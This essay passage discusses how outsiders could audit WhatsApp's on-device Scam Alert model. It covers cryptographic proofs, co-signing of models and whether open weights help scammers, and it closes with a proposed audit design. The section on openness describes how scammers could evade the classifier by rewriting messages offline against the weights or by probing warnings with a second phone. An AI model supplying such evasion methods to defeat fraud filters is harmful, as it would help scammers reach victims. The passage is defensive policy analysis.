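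The author of a hidden function would also have trouble getting results from it, because Meta sees Scam Alert's warnings only in a noisy total and wouldn't learn who had received a flagged message. Unfair warnings could still harm people. If the model flagged messages from an opposition party's volunteers, recipients might block them, and the party would lose support without knowing why. But the limits on what leaves the phone protect people from surveillance better than inspecting the weights does, so researchers should check those limits after every update, including updates to the app.

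### Proofs about what a scanner matches

Cryptography can provide firmer answers for systems that search for known images. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed proofs for scanners like Apple's, in which the list of hashes has to stay secret. With their methods, a company can prove three things to the public:

- Particular outside groups approved the list.
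- A particular lawful image is not on the list.
- Users will eventually be told if the system wrongly flagged them.

The second proof could reassure a newspaper that a famous protest photograph won't trigger a report. Such a proof is possible because an item is either on the list or not. The researchers acknowledge that these proofs can't settle whether anyone should scan private content, and the groups that approve a list can still make mistakes or give in to pressure.

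A scam classifier scores any message instead of matching it against a list, so nobody can prove that it ignores politics by showing that a particular entry is absent. The nearest equivalent is to prove what answers it gives to chosen messages. If the weights are public, anyone can check this by running the model. If the weights are secret, Meta could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model in the ledger gives a certain answer to a certain message, without revealing the model. Meta could also prove the model's error rate on a set of messages. Such a proof would cover only the messages in that set, so its value would depend on who chose them.

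Meta could borrow the first proof more directly. Cloudflare's signature now certifies that a model went through the logging process, not that anyone reviewed its behaviour. WhatsApp could load a model only after, say, two of three independent organisations had also signed it. A consumer group and a university might refuse to sign a model that had been changed to detect extremism. This would let outsiders block a new purpose that Meta had openly announced. However, Meta could still remove the rule by updating the app, and slow reviewers would delay protection against new scams.

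The third proof is unnecessary here, because Scam Alert shows the user every warning immediately. The sender, who may suffer more from a false positive, is never notified. Notifying senders would help honest ones complain, but it would help scammers much more.

### Whether openness helps scammers

A scammer with the weights could keep rewriting a message on their own computer until the model stopped flagging it. At 100 messages a second, which a small model could plausibly manage, they could test more than eight million versions a day without sending any. They could also use the weights to find which words raised the score, which would be more efficient than guessing.

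Scammers can still practise evading Scam Alert if its weights are secret. A scammer can turn it on on one phone, send messages from another and watch for warnings. This is slower than testing with the weights, and WhatsApp might block the sending account, but a few hundred attempts may be enough to find wording that works. Salman and colleagues roughly halved the accuracy of spam-filtering apps by altering messages, without access to the apps' weights. A well-resourced gang could also extract the model from a phone, and would have no reason to tell anyone.

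Secrecy therefore delays capable scammers and keeps out careless ones, but it also keeps out nearly all honest researchers. That tradeoff is poor if the secrecy lasts for years, but it may be reasonable for a few weeks after a new model learns to recognise a current scam.

Meta could give independent researchers the weights immediately and publish them when a newer model replaces the current one. Hashes matching the old ledger entry would prove that the published files were the ones people had used. Scammers would still learn something, since a new model often shares weaknesses with the previous one, but they would be practising on an outdated copy. Outsiders could check every past version for errors or a second purpose. For this to work, the researchers with early access must be free to publish their results, and somebody other than Meta should choose the researchers.

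### A proposed audit

Nobody appears to have carried out an audit of Scam Alert like the one proposed below. It would combine tests on the model's weights with evidence from real use, since each can reveal mistakes the other would miss.

1. **Fix the version.** The auditors note the ledger entry of the model they will test. They reveal their test messages only after Meta has recorded the model, so Meta can't train it to pass.
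2. **Build an independent test set.** Police and consumer groups supply scams reported after that date. The auditors add harmless messages that resemble scams, from recruiters, debt collectors, landlords and people with the wrong number, in every language the feature supports. They also include messages about elections, strikes, religion and abortion, to look for a second purpose.
3. **Test the model and the app.** The auditors run the messages through the weights, then send a sample to ordinary phones. If the answers differ, the phones may be using another model, or the app may have additional rules that the weights don't reveal.
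4. **Recruit volunteers.** People who agree to take part turn on Scam Alert and, after some weeks, review their chats with strangers, including those it didn't flag. They decide on their own phones whether each was a scam, and send the auditors only the answers. Nobody else has to read the messages, so the senders lose little privacy.
5. **Publish the results.** The report gives recall, precision and the false positive rate, with the uncertainty in each, and separate results for each language.

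The audit would need chats from many volunteers. If 1,000 people each had 30 chats with strangers, and one in 200 of those chats was a scam, the auditors would have 150 scams among 30,000 chats. That would be enough to estimate a recall of 80% to within about six percentage points. If the model flagged none of the other 29,850 chats, the auditors could be 95% confident that its false positive rate was below about one in 10,000. Chats from the same person tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty would be somewhat greater.

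Some volunteers would wrongly label a scam as harmless because they still believed it. The auditors should ask them again a few months later, when some may have realized they were deceived after losing money or being abandoned by a supposed fiancé. People who join a study about scams are also likely to be more careful than average, which could make the model look better or worse depending on which scammers pursue them. The independent test set doesn't have this problem, but the people who write it may not think of the harmless messages that real people send.

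The auditors couldn't repeat the volunteer study for every new model, but they could rerun the tests on the weights within hours of a new ledger entry. They could then recruit volunteers again if the error rates changed or Meta announced a new purpose. Meta would have to supply the weights promptly and promise not to interfere with the test accounts. It could also pay for the audit, provided that it couldn't choose the auditors or stop them from publishing.
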